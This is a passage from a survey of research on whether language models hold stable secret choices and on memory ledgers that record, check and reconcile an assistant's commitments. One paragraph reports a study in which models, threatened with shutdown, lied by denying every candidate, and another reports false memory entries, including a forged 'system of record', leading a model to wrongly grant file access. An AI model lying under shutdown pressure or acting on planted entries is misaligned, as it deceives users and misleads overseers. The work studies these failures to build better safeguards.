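In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for changes in a model's secret choice that never appear in the conversation. The model, called the host, received a numbered list of ten candidates, either numbers or named things, and had to pick one secretly. A second model asked it yes-or-no questions. After each answer, the software copied the conversation and asked the host, only in the copy, for the index of its target. The main game continued without that question, so the probe could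 not influence it.

In the number game, GPT-4o's target changed on 43% of turns and at least once in every dialogue. A third model, which checked the dialogues for contradictions, found none. The target can change without a contradiction because several candidates often fit the same answers. In an example from the paper, the target changes from an Arctic bear to a panda, and every answer so far is true of both. Luo and colleagues had set GPT-4o to give its most likely reply each time, so random variation doesn't explain the changes.

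Luo and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B, on 1,009 dialogues from the number game. One version of the training penalised the model when its probabilities for the ten candidates moved away from those at the first probe. Another used the standard training loss on its answers to the probe.

| Version of Qwen-2.5-14B | Turns on which the target changed | Dialogues with a visible contradiction |
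|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37% | 100% |
| Trained to keep its probabilities stable | 14% | 100% |
| Trained with the standard loss | 32% | 14% |
| Trained with both | 14% | 95% |

GPT-4o's results show that a host's target can change without any visible contradiction. The second row of the table shows the reverse, a much steadier target with a contradiction in every dialogue. The two kinds of consistency therefore need separate tests.

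Luo and colleagues define the measure in the last column as the share of dialogues *without* a violation, but they mark lower scores as better in their table and treat the measure as the share with a violation in their discussion. The figures here follow the table and the discussion. The sample also seems small, since the percentages for Qwen all fit a total of 21 dialogues, and many dialogues shared their opening turns.

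The second row also raises a doubt about what the probe measures. If the model looked up its target whenever it answered a question, a steadier target should have produced steadier answers. Its answers may have become somewhat steadier without this showing in the results, because a dialogue with one contradiction counts the same as a dialogue with ten. But training may also have taught the model to answer the probe consistently without much changing how it played.

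### A changed choice, or none

Luo and colleagues call the probabilities they measured a belief state and conclude that the model's target drifts. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, replies that there may have been no target to drift. In that paper's experiment, two newer open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, received ten numbered options and were told to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". At that point every run contained the same text, so the model was in the same state. When asked later for their choice, the models gave answers spread across all ten options, so the choice can't have already existed in that state.

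During a conversation, the system stores intermediate results for the text it has processed. Kocakir and Ugurdag explain that it computes these from the text and the model's fixed weights. Chance enters only when the model picks its next word, so the hardware keeps no record of a random choice that never became a word.

Shkolnikov also ran the game with a line in the context that stated the secret choice, such as index 8. The models then gave that option about 99.9% of the probability, and the drift fell to essentially zero. When the models picked an option themselves and the software added that pick to the history, later answers followed it about 99% of the time. So these models could reliably keep to a choice once it was in the text.

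This argument rules out a fresh choice in each run, but not a favourite that the model would arrive at every time, like the host that always uses PLANET. GPT-4o probably had no such favourite in Luo and colleagues' games, because a settled favourite should have survived a few yes-or-no questions, and the probes kept returning different targets. Most likely, GPT-4o had never made a choice and had only a leaning that each new exchange could shift.

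An earlier test supports the same conclusion. In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) told models to think of a number from 1 to 10 and asked, in separate runs, whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on. If a model has picked a number, its rates of saying yes must add up to 1 across the ten questions. For most of the 17 models, the total was close to 0, because they said no to almost everything. One version of GPT-4o came close to 1, mainly by saying yes to 7. But a total of 1 doesn't prove that a model picked a number, because a model that improvised its answers and said yes to each number a tenth of the time would get the same total.

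Models can settle on an answer before they write it. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a small Qwen model tasks such as deciding whether the sum of four numbers is even, with the verdict at the end of the reply. In the main tests, the model's probabilities settled on the eventual verdict 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict could be read. The model could work out that verdict again at any later turn because it follows from numbers in the prompt, but it could not do the same for a secret it had picked arbitrarily.

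Gemini, by contrast, did write down a choice, GALAXY, in its reasoning, but lost it when the reasoning disappeared. A system can prevent this by saving the choice elsewhere first. If the model never made a choice, no memory system can recover one, so the system has to make the model choose in writing at the start.

### Holding the choice in place

The model rewrites its private note every turn, so it could also change the secret without the user being able to tell. Kocakir and Ugurdag propose a stricter record. Before the first guess, a server draws the number and stores it where neither the player nor the model can read or change it. The server also publishes a hash, a kind of fingerprint computed from the number and a long random string. The random string prevents the player from working out the number by trying all 27,216 possibilities against the hash. At the end, the server reveals the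 number and the string, and the player checks them against the hash. This check would expose a changed number, because the server can't find a different one that matches the hash.

In this design, ordinary code scores every guess and the model only reports the result, because models can make mistakes even when they are given the secret. In another game, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o pick an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing its size, weight and other properties with those of familiar things. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 173 of 200 games. When they named the object at each step and supplied the correct rankings, it still did so in 145. GPT-4o is now an old model, and Kocakir and Ugurdag have not tested how an assistant performs with their scheme.

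A model can also deny a choice it has written down. *Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which the host model had to write its selected object in a labelled field on every turn. The researchers then forked the conversation and asked about each remaining candidate. Under neutral instructions, none of the three models ever denied every candidate. When the instructions included a threat to shut the model down if it lost, Qwen3 235B denied every candidate in 42% of games and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 27%, while GPT-4o never did.

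For the party planner, this suggests storing the maximum price before the first email is sent and having a program compare each offer with it. The model would still write the emails, but only the program would determine whether an offer was within the limit.

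## Turning statements into ledger entries

A maximum price is easy to store, because it is one number with one meaning. Most of an assistant's commitments sit inside ordinary sentences, and software has to turn those sentences into entries before it can check anything against them. Suppose the planner's first reply about the hall was:

> The venue's page lists a capacity of 80, so the hall should suit your 70 guests. I'll book it once you've fixed the date.

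The software has to pick out the commitments and restate each one so that it makes sense on its own, for example by replacing "it" with "the hall". It then has to check whether the ledger already holds the same commitment, and attach the speaker, source, time and some indication of confidence. Language models usually do most of this work, and they can alter a commitment at any step.

### A commitment store run by model calls

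In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) built a debating platform that follows a formal system by Henry Prakken, in the tradition of Walton and Krabbe. People and models debated UK politics in free text, and after each turn a series of model calls updated the speaker's commitment store.

The first call gives each sentence exactly one of six labels. The labels for questions and for requests for reasons leave the store unchanged. The other four change it:

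| Label | Example about the hall | Effect on the speaker's store |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | "The hall holds 80 people." | adds the statement |
| Since | "The venue's page lists 80." | adds the reason |
| Concede | "I accept that dinner will cost 30 a head." | adds the other side's statement |
| Retract | "I no longer think the hall holds 80." | removes the statement |

The model's input also includes the two previous turns, because a statement like "The venue's page lists 80" is a reason if someone has just asked why, and a new claim otherwise.

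Before adding a statement, the software uses another call to check whether the statement is "already in or semantically similar to" the speaker's commitments, and discards it if so. To handle retractions, the software uses one call to check whether the speaker has withdrawn anything and a second to list the statements to remove.

This procedure doesn't fit the planner's reply well. The reply's first sentence contains a capacity, a conclusion and the link between them, but it can have only one label. Because nobody has challenged the planner, the rules label the whole sentence a claim, and the store doesn't separately record that the conclusion is based on the capacity. No label suits the promise to book. These gaps matter little in a political debate, but an assistant's ledger needs a label for promises and a field for grounds.

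The duplicate check could do more harm. "The hall holds 60 people" differs from the stored claim only in the number, so a model might classify the two as similar, and the software would then discard the correction.

Robinson and colleagues give accuracy figures only for the labelling step. On 60 test sentences, the three models they tried had macro-F1 scores of about 0.60 to 0.62, where 1 is perfect and both missed and wrong labels lower the score. Many of the errors came from confusing questions with requests for reasons, which does no harm to a commitment store. With both labels removed, GPT-4o still scored only about 0.75.

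A debate ended when a speaker conceded the opponent's opening claim or retracted their own, and each model judged for itself whether it had done either. A human ranked first by debates won, although crowdworkers found all nine model set-ups more persuasive than any of the 13 humans. But a model that fails to recognise its own concessions loses fewer debates, so this ranking is weak evidence of who argued better. For the same reason, a ledger should probably not rely on a model to judge whether it has withdrawn its own commitments.

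### Choosing what to record

Products already make this choice for facts about users. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Das and colleagues (2026) studied 2,050 memory entries written by ChatGPT, taken from conversation histories that 80 users donated. ChatGPT wrote about one entry for every 11 user messages in the conversations concerned. For 96% of entries, the user's message contained no request to remember something, judging by trigger words such as "store" and "note that". Dash and colleagues found that 84% of the entries were directly grounded in what the user had said.

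Memories built around the user often leave out what the assistant said. *Reglos* (Yang, Yuan et al., 2026) presents a memory system for personal assistants and compares it with three others. On 56 questions about the assistant's earlier statements, the other three scored between 61% and 73%, while a plain search of the raw conversation scored 100%. The facts Reglos extracts mostly concern the user, but it scored 98% because it also keeps excerpts of the conversation.

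Yang and colleagues also traced 159 wrong answers that Reglos gave during development. In 16% of them, the user had stated the relevant fact but the system never recorded it. In only 4%, the system had recorded the fact but failed to retrieve it.

Software can also record a statement under the wrong speaker. *TrackMem* (Cheung, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial investment assistant whose memory at first recorded figures from the assistant's replies as the user's commitments. It now records a figure as the user's only if the user states or adopts it. An early version of Reglos misread withdrawals, storing "please forget that I take sertraline" as an emphasised memory because its extraction prompt treated the message as a request to remember.

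### Matching new statements with old ones

TrackMem avoids some of the trouble with duplicates by separating figures that a speaker may revise, such as a price target, from observations, such as a market level on a certain date. A revised target replaces the old one, which stays in the history, while each observation is kept under its own date. In the party example, the maximum price is a revisable figure and the listed capacity is an observation. The page listed a capacity of 80 at the first session and 60 at the later one, and both entries remain true as records of what it listed.

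When TrackMem can't determine whether a new figure revises an old one, it makes a new entry. Cheung and colleagues reason that a duplicate entry is less harmful than a wrong merge, which would overwrite a valid value. Reglos similarly keeps every new fact if the model call that compares new facts with old ones fails.

This structure seems to help. TrackMem scored 86.5% on questions about revised figures when Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered, against 73.4% for the next-best memory system. Its lead was smaller with a second model, 84.4% to 80.5%. With Gemini, a plain search that found about as many of the relevant messages scored 16 points lower than TrackMem on these questions, because the retrieved text didn't mark which figure was current.

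### How a remark becomes a fact

Restating a remark as a standalone sentence can remove the speaker's doubt. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave the memory products Mem0 and LangMem remarks about a fictional employee, Alice. In one message, a complaint about a coffee machine, the speaker mentioned in passing that Alice "made admin last Friday". Mem0 stored "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026."

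Most of the remarks Kwon calls hedged are merely casual. The speaker expresses no doubt about the promotion, so the stored sentence is a fair summary, though it omits the speaker and the setting. A smaller test used real hedges and a third product, Zep, with twelve cases of each kind. Zep never stored "probably an admin" as a plain fact, but it did store "rumor has it" claims that way in 11 cases, and it dropped the attribution from claims attributed to someone in all 12.

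Kwon then tested which details affect a model that reads the entry. The model controlled access to files and received one false statement that Alice was an administrator. The table gives the share of requests it wrongly granted.

| Wording of the entry | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's clearance is admin | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| The same, with "a user states" | 81% | 47% | 79% |
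| The same, with a forged "system of record" | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Alice is reportedly an admin | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Alice is probably an admin | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Recorded as admin but never verified | 0% | 1% | 0% |

The 81% figure depends on the mix of requests and amounts to treating the false role as real. Naming the source beside a flat assertion therefore made little difference, except with Haiku, but expressing doubt within the claim usually mattered. If the user says "I think it takes about 80, my sister went there once", the entry should read "The user thinks the hall holds about 80 people" rather than "The hall holds 80 people" with "source: user" attached.

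When Kwon used the extraction prompt to tell the model to preserve hedges, wrong grants based on hearsay fell from 45% to 10%, and entries from confident statements remained usable.

A carefully worded entry can still become outdated if the system never sees a later change. In another test, Alice's promotion was real, but her employer later revoked it. When the same session mentioned the revocation, both products recorded it and the model granted none of 16 improper requests. When the revocation came up in a session the system never saw, the model granted 69% of requests with Mem0 and 75% with LangMem. A word-for-word copy of the original remark would have been just as outdated. Mem0's entry included an approximate date, but Sonnet 4.6 still acted on the entry.

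Checking a second source was more effective. In a related test with a false memory, Kwon gave three models a reliable staff directory to check, and wrong grants fell to zero. For the planner, the equivalent is rereading the venue's page before booking.

### The damage from a wrong entry

In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) measured how misstatements in memory entries affect an assistant's answers. They altered the entries behind questions that an assistant with a memory of text and images had answered correctly, then asked the questions again. As a control, they reordered the sentences in the same entries without changing any facts.

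Replacing a fact with a plausible wrong value raised the failure rate from 2% in the control to 45%. Removing the fact raised it from 3% to 28%. When a fact was replaced, 97% of the wrong answers quoted the altered entry as evidence, so they looked well supported. The increase was 68 points when no other record held the fact and 10 points when another record did.

In these tests, a missing entry did less harm than a false one, so when a figure is unclear, it is better for the writer to omit it or copy the original words. The results don't show how often such errors occur. Of the natural failures that Jiang and colleagues could explain in a smaller system, they attributed 18% to writing.

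The model rarely caught the planted values by itself, and it found no fault in two thirds of these cases when it reviewed its answers without being told that they were wrong. It did better on natural failures when it could reread the original messages and rewrite faulty entries. On questions about conflicting information, its repair procedure raised accuracy from 46% to 73%, and Jiang and colleagues attribute much of this gain to recovering details that the first write had lost. A ledger allows such repairs only if each entry points to its source message. Errors can also spread as a model rereads and rewrites its own record.

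### Recording who said what

Reglos stores each fact with the messages it came from, when it holds, when the system learned it, and whether it is the user's belief, an objective fact or something the assistant said. It never rewrites the text of a fact. If the user changes their mind, it marks the old fact as no longer valid and adds a new one.

These labels depend on the model reading the conversation correctly. On 522 four-option questions about preferences that belonged to someone other than the user, Reglos answered 35.4% correctly, and the other memory systems 20.5% or less. Guessing would give 25%. Yang and colleagues explain that the system records a sister's or colleague's preference as the user's own, and every later step relies on that record. The three labels also don't cover a third person's views. Reglos had scored 21.3% before an update that, among other changes, labelled whose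 life each exchange described.

### Keeping competing explanations

Sometimes the evidence supports more than one conclusion. If an online service times out several times, an assistant might record that the service has failed and never try it again, when it was only busy. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, store both explanations, each with a score between 0 and 1, and show them together. When new evidence of strength *e* supports an explanation with score *p*, the new score is:

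> 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *e*), up to a maximum of 0.99

Suppose "the hall holds 80" has a score of 0.8 from the venue's page, and an email from the venue supports it with strength 0.7. The score becomes 1 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.94. The formula treats the two sources as independent, so reading the same page twice would also raise the score.

The rules for conflicts are cruder. The system raises or lowers the score of each new conclusion to fit between 0.7 and 0.9, and cuts the score of any conclusion it contradicts to 0.25. If a guest then says "maybe it's 60", the guess enters at 0.7 or more and the well-supported 80 drops to 0.25. The model still sees both, but the guess ranks higher. Liao and colleagues say that the scores are not calibrated probabilities, as this example illustrates.

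The system completed 58.7% of tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, against 54.0% for the next-best method. It also corrected planted errors nearly twice as often as a memory with single conclusions. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, it averaged 42.4 with GPT-4o mini, slightly above the 41.0 published for Mem0.

Liao and colleagues report that their LoCoMo score fell to 22.6 when they replaced the probabilistic memory with an ordinary one. But Mem0 isn't probabilistic either and scored far higher, so the replacement probably removed more than the probabilities.

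### Weighing sources by reliability

In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, Singh (2026) replaced probability updates with a rule that kept only the latest value. On 385 LoCoMo questions, the score fell from 36.8 to 36.3. Singh's explanation for the small difference is that these conversations seldom contain contradictory statements of differing reliability, so the latest value is usually right.

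Singh then had a model rate the reliability of each statement from its wording, and used the rating to decide how far the statement should shift the stored probabilities. Suppose the planner gives 80 a probability of 90% and 60 the other 10%. If the venue's page now lists 60, with a reliability of 0.95, the probability of 80 becomes:

> (0.9 × 0.05) ÷ (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 32%

On 48 short invented scenarios with changing or contradictory statements, this method always found the current value. Keeping the latest value found it in 67% of them, and a model that read all the original statements found it in 90%. Singh designed these scenarios so that confident statements were true and hedged ones were false. In 12 other scenarios, where the false statements sounded confident, the method was always wrong.

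The model gave an average reliability of 0.96 to confidently worded false statements such as "Confirmed: the database is now MongoDB, verified". Singh therefore capped each statement's reliability according to the channel it came through, with a low cap for web pages, for example. In a simulation, 50 false statements from a channel capped at 0.2 never overturned a belief based on four trusted statements, but they always did without the caps. The defence failed when a trusted tool passed on the false statements, unless the system traced them to their origin. Singh did not build that tracing.

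The caps also block true corrections. When accurate corrections came through a channel capped at 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. The formula suggests this happens because, with two possible values, a statement with a reliability below 0.5 counts as evidence against the value it gives. If a guest says the hall holds 60 and the planner assigns this a reliability of 0.25, the planner's confidence that it holds 80 rises from 90% to 96%. A planner would do better to treat such a remark as a reason to check the venue's page.

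## Finding and resolving clashes between answers

Once a ledger has more than a few entries, a new statement can clash with an old one without anyone noticing. This is especially likely when it takes a step of reasoning to see the clash, as with "the hall holds 60 people" and "the hall suits 70 guests". The software has to find these clashes, and then there has to be a way to decide which entry to keep.

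### Noticing a contradiction

*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) suggests that many open-weight models would not flag a clash if they were simply shown their earlier claims alongside a new one. The paper tested models on contradictory premises, where the right response was to notice the contradiction instead of answering "true" or "false". All five models with ordinary instruction training scored zero, and two larger ones failed almost completely. Models trained to reason did better, but none reached 95%. Most models were given only about 20 questions, so the exact scores mean little, but the zeros are some evidence that a ledger needs a separate step that looks only for clashes.

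*VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025) describes such a step for scoring the replies of dialogue systems. A model splits each reply into separate claims and checks each one against a reference document and a list of claims from earlier turns. A claim is added to the list if the evidence supports it, or if it is an opinion or personal remark that no document could settle.

To test this on contradictions, Lewis and colleagues used 500 dialogues. In half of them, a speaker contradicts an earlier turn. They varied the information they gave the model for judging each claim. The table gives F1 scores out of 100. In the last column, a model judged the reply as a whole rather than claim by claim.

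| Model | List of earlier claims | Conversation | Both | Direct judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.9 | 85.1 | 86.1 | 89.1 |
| GPT-4o | 72.7 | 76.2 | 82.0 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.6 | 69.9 | 74.6 | 71.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.6 | 50.0 | 72.7 | 65.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 | 19.1 | 42.7 | 67.0 |

The conversation was more useful than the list for every model. Adding the list to the conversation helped the weaker models a lot but barely helped GPT-5. Llama's score of 67.0 is only slightly above the 66.7 that a checker would get by answering "contradiction" every time.

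The list did badly alone because a claim can lose its context when a model restates it. Lewis and colleagues give the example of a speaker whose brother lives out of town according to one claim and in the city according to another. The claims alone could describe two brothers, but the conversation makes clear that there is only one. This is a problem for a ledger that spans sessions, because the checker usually has only the entries. It is another reason to link each entry to its source message.

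A checker can also flag too much. *TWIST* (2026), a proposed benchmark for memory systems, gives the example of Caroline, who says in session 4 that she would never move back to Europe and in session 17 that she is applying for jobs in Stockholm. A system has to point out the reversal without being asked and cite both remarks. The benchmark also measures false alarms, because a system that flagged every remark connected with Sweden would catch this reversal too.

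### Weighing answers against rules

Finding a clash doesn't settle which answer is wrong. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) stored a model's yes-or-no answers outside the model and used a program to revise those that clashed with the rest. Several later systems adapted this method.

They call each stored answer a belief, by which they mean only that the system gives that answer. It consists of a sentence, a label of true or false, and a weight between 0 and 1 taken from the model's confidence. Rules link the sentences. A rule such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail" also has a weight, which is the penalty for breaking it. A rule applies if the stored answers affirm its condition, and they violate it if they also deny its conclusion. The measure of inconsistency is then:

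> inconsistency = number of violated rules ÷ number of rules that apply

Consistency is 1 minus this figure.

Suppose the model has answered that a poodle is a dog, with weight 0.9, and that a poodle has no tail, with weight 0.6. The rule that dogs have tails has weight 0.8. One rule applies and the answers violate it, so inconsistency is 1 ÷ 1, or 100%. There are three simple ways to deal with the clash:

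| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Decide that a poodle is not a dog | 0.9 |
| Decide that a poodle has a tail | 0.6 |
| Keep both answers and break the rule | 0.8 |

The option with the lowest penalty is to change the answer about the poodle's tail to yes, which reduces inconsistency to zero. If the model's confidence that the poodle has no tail had been higher, with a weight of 0.85, the option with the lowest penalty would have been to break the rule, at 0.8. Both answers would then stand, and inconsistency would remain at 100%. The method therefore leaves a contradiction in place when removing it would incur a larger penalty.

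With thousands of answers and rules, changing one answer to fix a clash can cause several others. Kassner and colleagues therefore treated all the answers and rules together as a weighted MaxSAT problem, and used a constraint solver to search for the assignment of true and false with the lowest total penalty. They first rescaled the model's confidences by a factor tuned on separate data, since 0.9 may not mean the same thing for a model's answer as for a rule.

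The solver changes only the stored answers. A second mechanism, called feedback, is meant to improve the model's own answers by adding three earlier answers to the prompt for a new question. For example, the model wrongly answered that swallows have gills. When the prompt included its earlier answer that swallows are not fish, it correctly answered that they don't have gills. The earlier answers were either chosen at random from those about the same animal or plant, or were the ones most likely to clash with the new answer according to the rules.

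### What the BeliefBank experiment found

The model was Macaw, a question-answering system small and old by current standards. It answered questions on 12,525 facts about 85 animals and plants, and its answers went into the store in ten equal batches. The researchers had gathered 2,612 rules, mostly by selecting and checking entries in ConceptNet, a public database of common knowledge. The rest each named two categories, such as bird and fish, that nothing can belong to at once. The table gives the scores after the last question.

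| System | Accuracy (F1) | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw alone | 69.3 | 72.5% |
| With three random earlier answers on the same subject | 77.8 | 72.3% |
| With the three most relevant earlier answers | 79.5 | 81.0% |
| With the solver | 85.8 | 96.0% |
| With the solver and relevant answers | 86.6 | 97.0% |

Random earlier answers raised accuracy by 8.5 points without making the system any more consistent. Answers about unrelated subjects made no significant difference to either measure. Kassner and colleagues could only guess why earlier answers help a model. These answers might direct it to the relevant facts or clear up an ambiguity, such as whether "swallow" means the bird.

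The solver's advantage grew as the store of answers grew. It was 3 points more accurate than Macaw alone after the first tenth of the questions and 16.5 points more accurate by the end, when each answer could be compared with more related answers. An assistant with only a few loosely connected entries would probably gain closer to 3 points.

The solver also made mistakes, such as changing Macaw's correct answer that a rat is not a cat to "a rat is a cat". According to the stored answers, rats have tails and catch mice, and several weak rules counted such features as signs of a cat. Together, these rules outweighed the strong rule that a rat is not a feline. Three rules weighing 0.4 each are enough to outweigh one weighing 1.0, even if all three reflect the same superficial resemblance.

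Feedback caused new errors when an early answer was wrong. Macaw could correctly identify a poodle as a dog, but when the context included its earlier mistake that a poodle is not a mammal, it answered that a poodle is not a dog. The order of questions therefore matters, and a ledger that feeds entries back can spread a mistake to questions the model would have answered correctly without it.

### Why consistency made the answers more accurate

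Consistency raised accuracy here partly because the rules were good. People had checked most of them, and the researchers tuned the rules' weights to maximize accuracy on 1,072 facts about seven other animals and plants.

Macaw's mistakes were also of a kind that the solver could correct more easily. Macaw accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. For example, it accepted that a poodle is a bathroom. Such mistakes tend to be isolated and to contradict the correct answers around them. When Macaw answered that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate, the solver had to reject one of the two answers. Rejecting "plant" would also have clashed with the answer that a pine is a tree, so the solver rejected "vertebrate".

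The gain is probably exaggerated because the solver enforced the same rules that the researchers used to make the answer key. They labelled by hand only the facts that no other fact implied, then used the rules to derive the other labels. Making Macaw's answers fit the rules better therefore also brought them closer to the key, even in any cases where a rule was wrong about a particular animal.

*Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) tested models on relations among 11 to 51 objects and found that none was completely self-consistent. When errors were sparse, two repair methods could remove the inconsistencies and recover the true arrangement. When errors are common, the wrong answers may be consistent with one another and outnumber the right ones, so a repair could keep the wrong ones.

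A model can also give the same wrong answer every time it is asked a question. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that larger models made fewer inconsistent errors, but these repeated errors stayed as common or became more common. All four types of detection method it tested struggled to find them. If this holds for current models, comparing repeated answers will miss a growing share of their errors. Rules that connect different questions might still expose some of them. Evidence from a second model helped in that study, because different models often make different repeated errors.

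The planner's ledger has another problem that doesn't arise with facts about animals. Suppose it contains "the hall holds 80" with weight 0.7 and "the hall suits 70 guests" with weight 0.6, and the planner now reads "the hall holds 60" on the venue's page, with weight 0.9. Accepting the new figure means giving up both old entries, with a total weight of 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3. Rejecting it means giving up only 0.9, so a solver that treats the rules as unbreakable rejects the correct figure.

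But the system inferred the second entry solely from the first, so the solver has counted the same evidence twice. If it counted that evidence once, it would weigh 0.7 against 0.9 and accept the new figure. BeliefBank records which sentences imply which others, but not which answers the system inferred from others. It also stores no dates, so the solver can't use them to favor the newer page.

### Rules that models supply

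Few assistants will have 2,612 vetted rules about the subject at hand. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) replaces such rules with a second model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. The paper's system, ConCoRD, takes several candidate answers to each question, uses the second model to compare them in pairs, and gives the results to a solver.

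In one example, the first model's most likely answer to both "What is the capital of Afghanistan?" and "What is the capital of Georgia?" is Tbilisi. The second model detects that Tbilisi can't be the capital of both. The solver then changes the answer for Afghanistan to the next most likely answer, Kabul, and keeps the answer for Georgia.

On BeliefBank's questions, ConCoRD raised the F1 score of the same size of Macaw from 83.1 to 91.4 and its consistency from 83.5% to 92.0%. Macaw's starting score differs from the one in the BeliefBank paper, so the two papers' gains are not directly comparable. Replacing the second model with BeliefBank's own rules gave higher consistency (93.4%) but a lower F1 score (86.2). Mitchell and colleagues suggest that ConCoRD had the better F1 score because it discards doubtful relations, whereas the fixed rules apply rigidly. With a larger Macaw, ConCoRD scored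 higher than the fixed rules on both measures.

The balance between the two models' judgements must be set carefully. A setting of 1 keeps the first model's answers unchanged, while at 0 its confidence has no effect and answers are chosen only for how well they agree. Mitchell and colleagues found that the best setting varied by task and mattered more than the cut-off for doubtful relations, so a ledger would need some trusted answers for tuning the balance.

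ConCoRD can also treat a sentence from outside the model as fixed. Mitchell and colleagues gave it a relevant sentence from a reference text, which the solver used to choose among a model's four leading answers. This approach would suit a figure that the planner has just confirmed with the venue. However, the gains were small. One model's score rose from 31.4 to 32.8, whereas always picking the best of the four answers would have scored 39.3.

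A later system, REFLEX, takes its rules from the same model that answers the questions. In *Language Models with Rationality*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023) have the model give reasons for each possible answer to a multiple-choice question, then reasons for those reasons, and so on. The model also judges whether each statement is true and whether the reasons at each step support the conclusion. The program adds the negation of every statement and counts accepting both as a clash. A solver then looks for the repair with the lowest total penalty. Each question produces over 350 statements on average.

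On three sets of science questions, consistency rose from 86–88% to about 96%. Accuracy changed by at most one percentage point, rising on two sets and falling slightly on the third. These tests used another old model, with 11 billion parameters.

An analysis of 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong helps explain why accuracy stayed flat. In about 30% of them, the model hadn't produced a rule needed for the right answer, and in another 30% it held a false belief that the solver didn't correct. About 10% involved false rules. From "some people don't mind not moving for an hour" and "breathing is a kind of movement", the model derived "some people don't mind not breathing for an hour". In another case, it correctly rejected the claim that river deltas always provide fresh water. But it also assigned high confidence to the claims that deltas are reservoirs and that reservoirs always provide fresh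 water, so the solver reversed the correct answer.

When a model supplies both the answers and the rules, one misunderstanding can corrupt both, and the solver has no independent information to check them against. That probably explains some of the difference from BeliefBank, though the questions were also harder and the answer key did not come from the rules. REFLEX builds a new set of statements for each question and keeps none of them. For future work, Kassner and colleagues suggest keeping a lasting set to make answers agree across questions.

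### Contradictions across related questions

*Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) tests larger models on groups of about five related questions. Each group concerns one of 390 case files, such as a meeting schedule with limits on room capacity. For each question, the model must decide whether the case file proves a statement, disproves it or leaves it open. In one example, a model answers that two meetings can overlap, and later that no overlap exceeds the room's capacity, although this one would.

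After each answer, the model translates its commitment into a logical formula, and a solver checks whether the case file and all the commitments so far can be true together. If they can't, the solver picks out a small group of statements that conflict on their own. The model receives this group and proposes a repair, which may change the new answer, weaken it or withdraw earlier ones. Among the repairs that work, the system prefers the one that withdraws the fewest earlier commitments, following the principle of minimal change from the theory of belief revision. After two failed attempts, the system records the new answer as "unknown".

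The results for DeepSeek-R1 were as follows:

| Method | Correct answers | Groups without a contradiction | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 80% | 56% | 1.00 |
| Reasoning before answering | 84% | 60% | 1.16 |
| Majority vote of 20 answers | 86% | 63% | 2.75 |
| Solver check | 82% | 88% | 1.30 |
| Solver check and repair | 85% | 94% | 1.55 |

On all five models that went through the full set of tests, majority voting was one point more accurate than checking and repairing, but 30 to 35 points less consistent. Voting settles each question separately, so the winning answers may contradict each other. A user who cares about single answers would gain slightly from voting, though it takes much longer. Someone who has to act on all the answers together, as with a schedule, would do better with checking and repairing.

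The check misses an important kind of error, a wrong answer that contradicts nothing. If a case file leaves open whether a meeting is in Room 1, the answer "proved" is wrong but still passes. An answer of "unknown" can't cause a contradiction either, because it commits the model to nothing, so a system that always gave it would look perfectly consistent. Salla and colleagues report that the share of "unknown" answers barely changed when they added the checks, so a rise in such answers doesn't explain their gains. However, some of their figures are hard to reconcile. A second table gives DeepSeek-R1's accuracy without the solver as 68% instead of 80%, so the comparisons between methods are more trustworthy than the scores.

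The preference for keeping earlier commitments makes sense when the case file never changes. It would work badly for the party planner, because the system would first try to revise the new capacity of 60 to keep the entries based on 80.

### Letting people decide

In one BeliefBank run, Kassner and colleagues had a person correct every wrong entry after the first tenth of the questions, about six corrections on average. By the end, accuracy and consistency were each 2 points higher, beyond the direct effect of the corrections, because the solver had better entries to work from.

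Some conflicts have no right answer for a program to find. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) collects examples from memories about users. A user may like different types of restaurant in different settings, then ask for a recommendation without mentioning the setting. Or they may repeatedly take up and drop a habit. A solver with a rule against holding two preferences would keep whichever one incurs the lower penalty, when it would be better to ask the user.

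*Memanto* (2026) describes a memory system that alerts the agent before saving an entry that conflicts with an existing one. If the memory holds a project deadline of 15 April and the agent tries to add 1 May, the system shows it both dates and lets it replace the old entry, keep the old entry, or keep both and flag them for a person to review. The system compares a new entry only with similar entries of the same type, so it would probably catch a conflict between capacities of 60 and 80 but miss that the new capacity undermines a promise to book.

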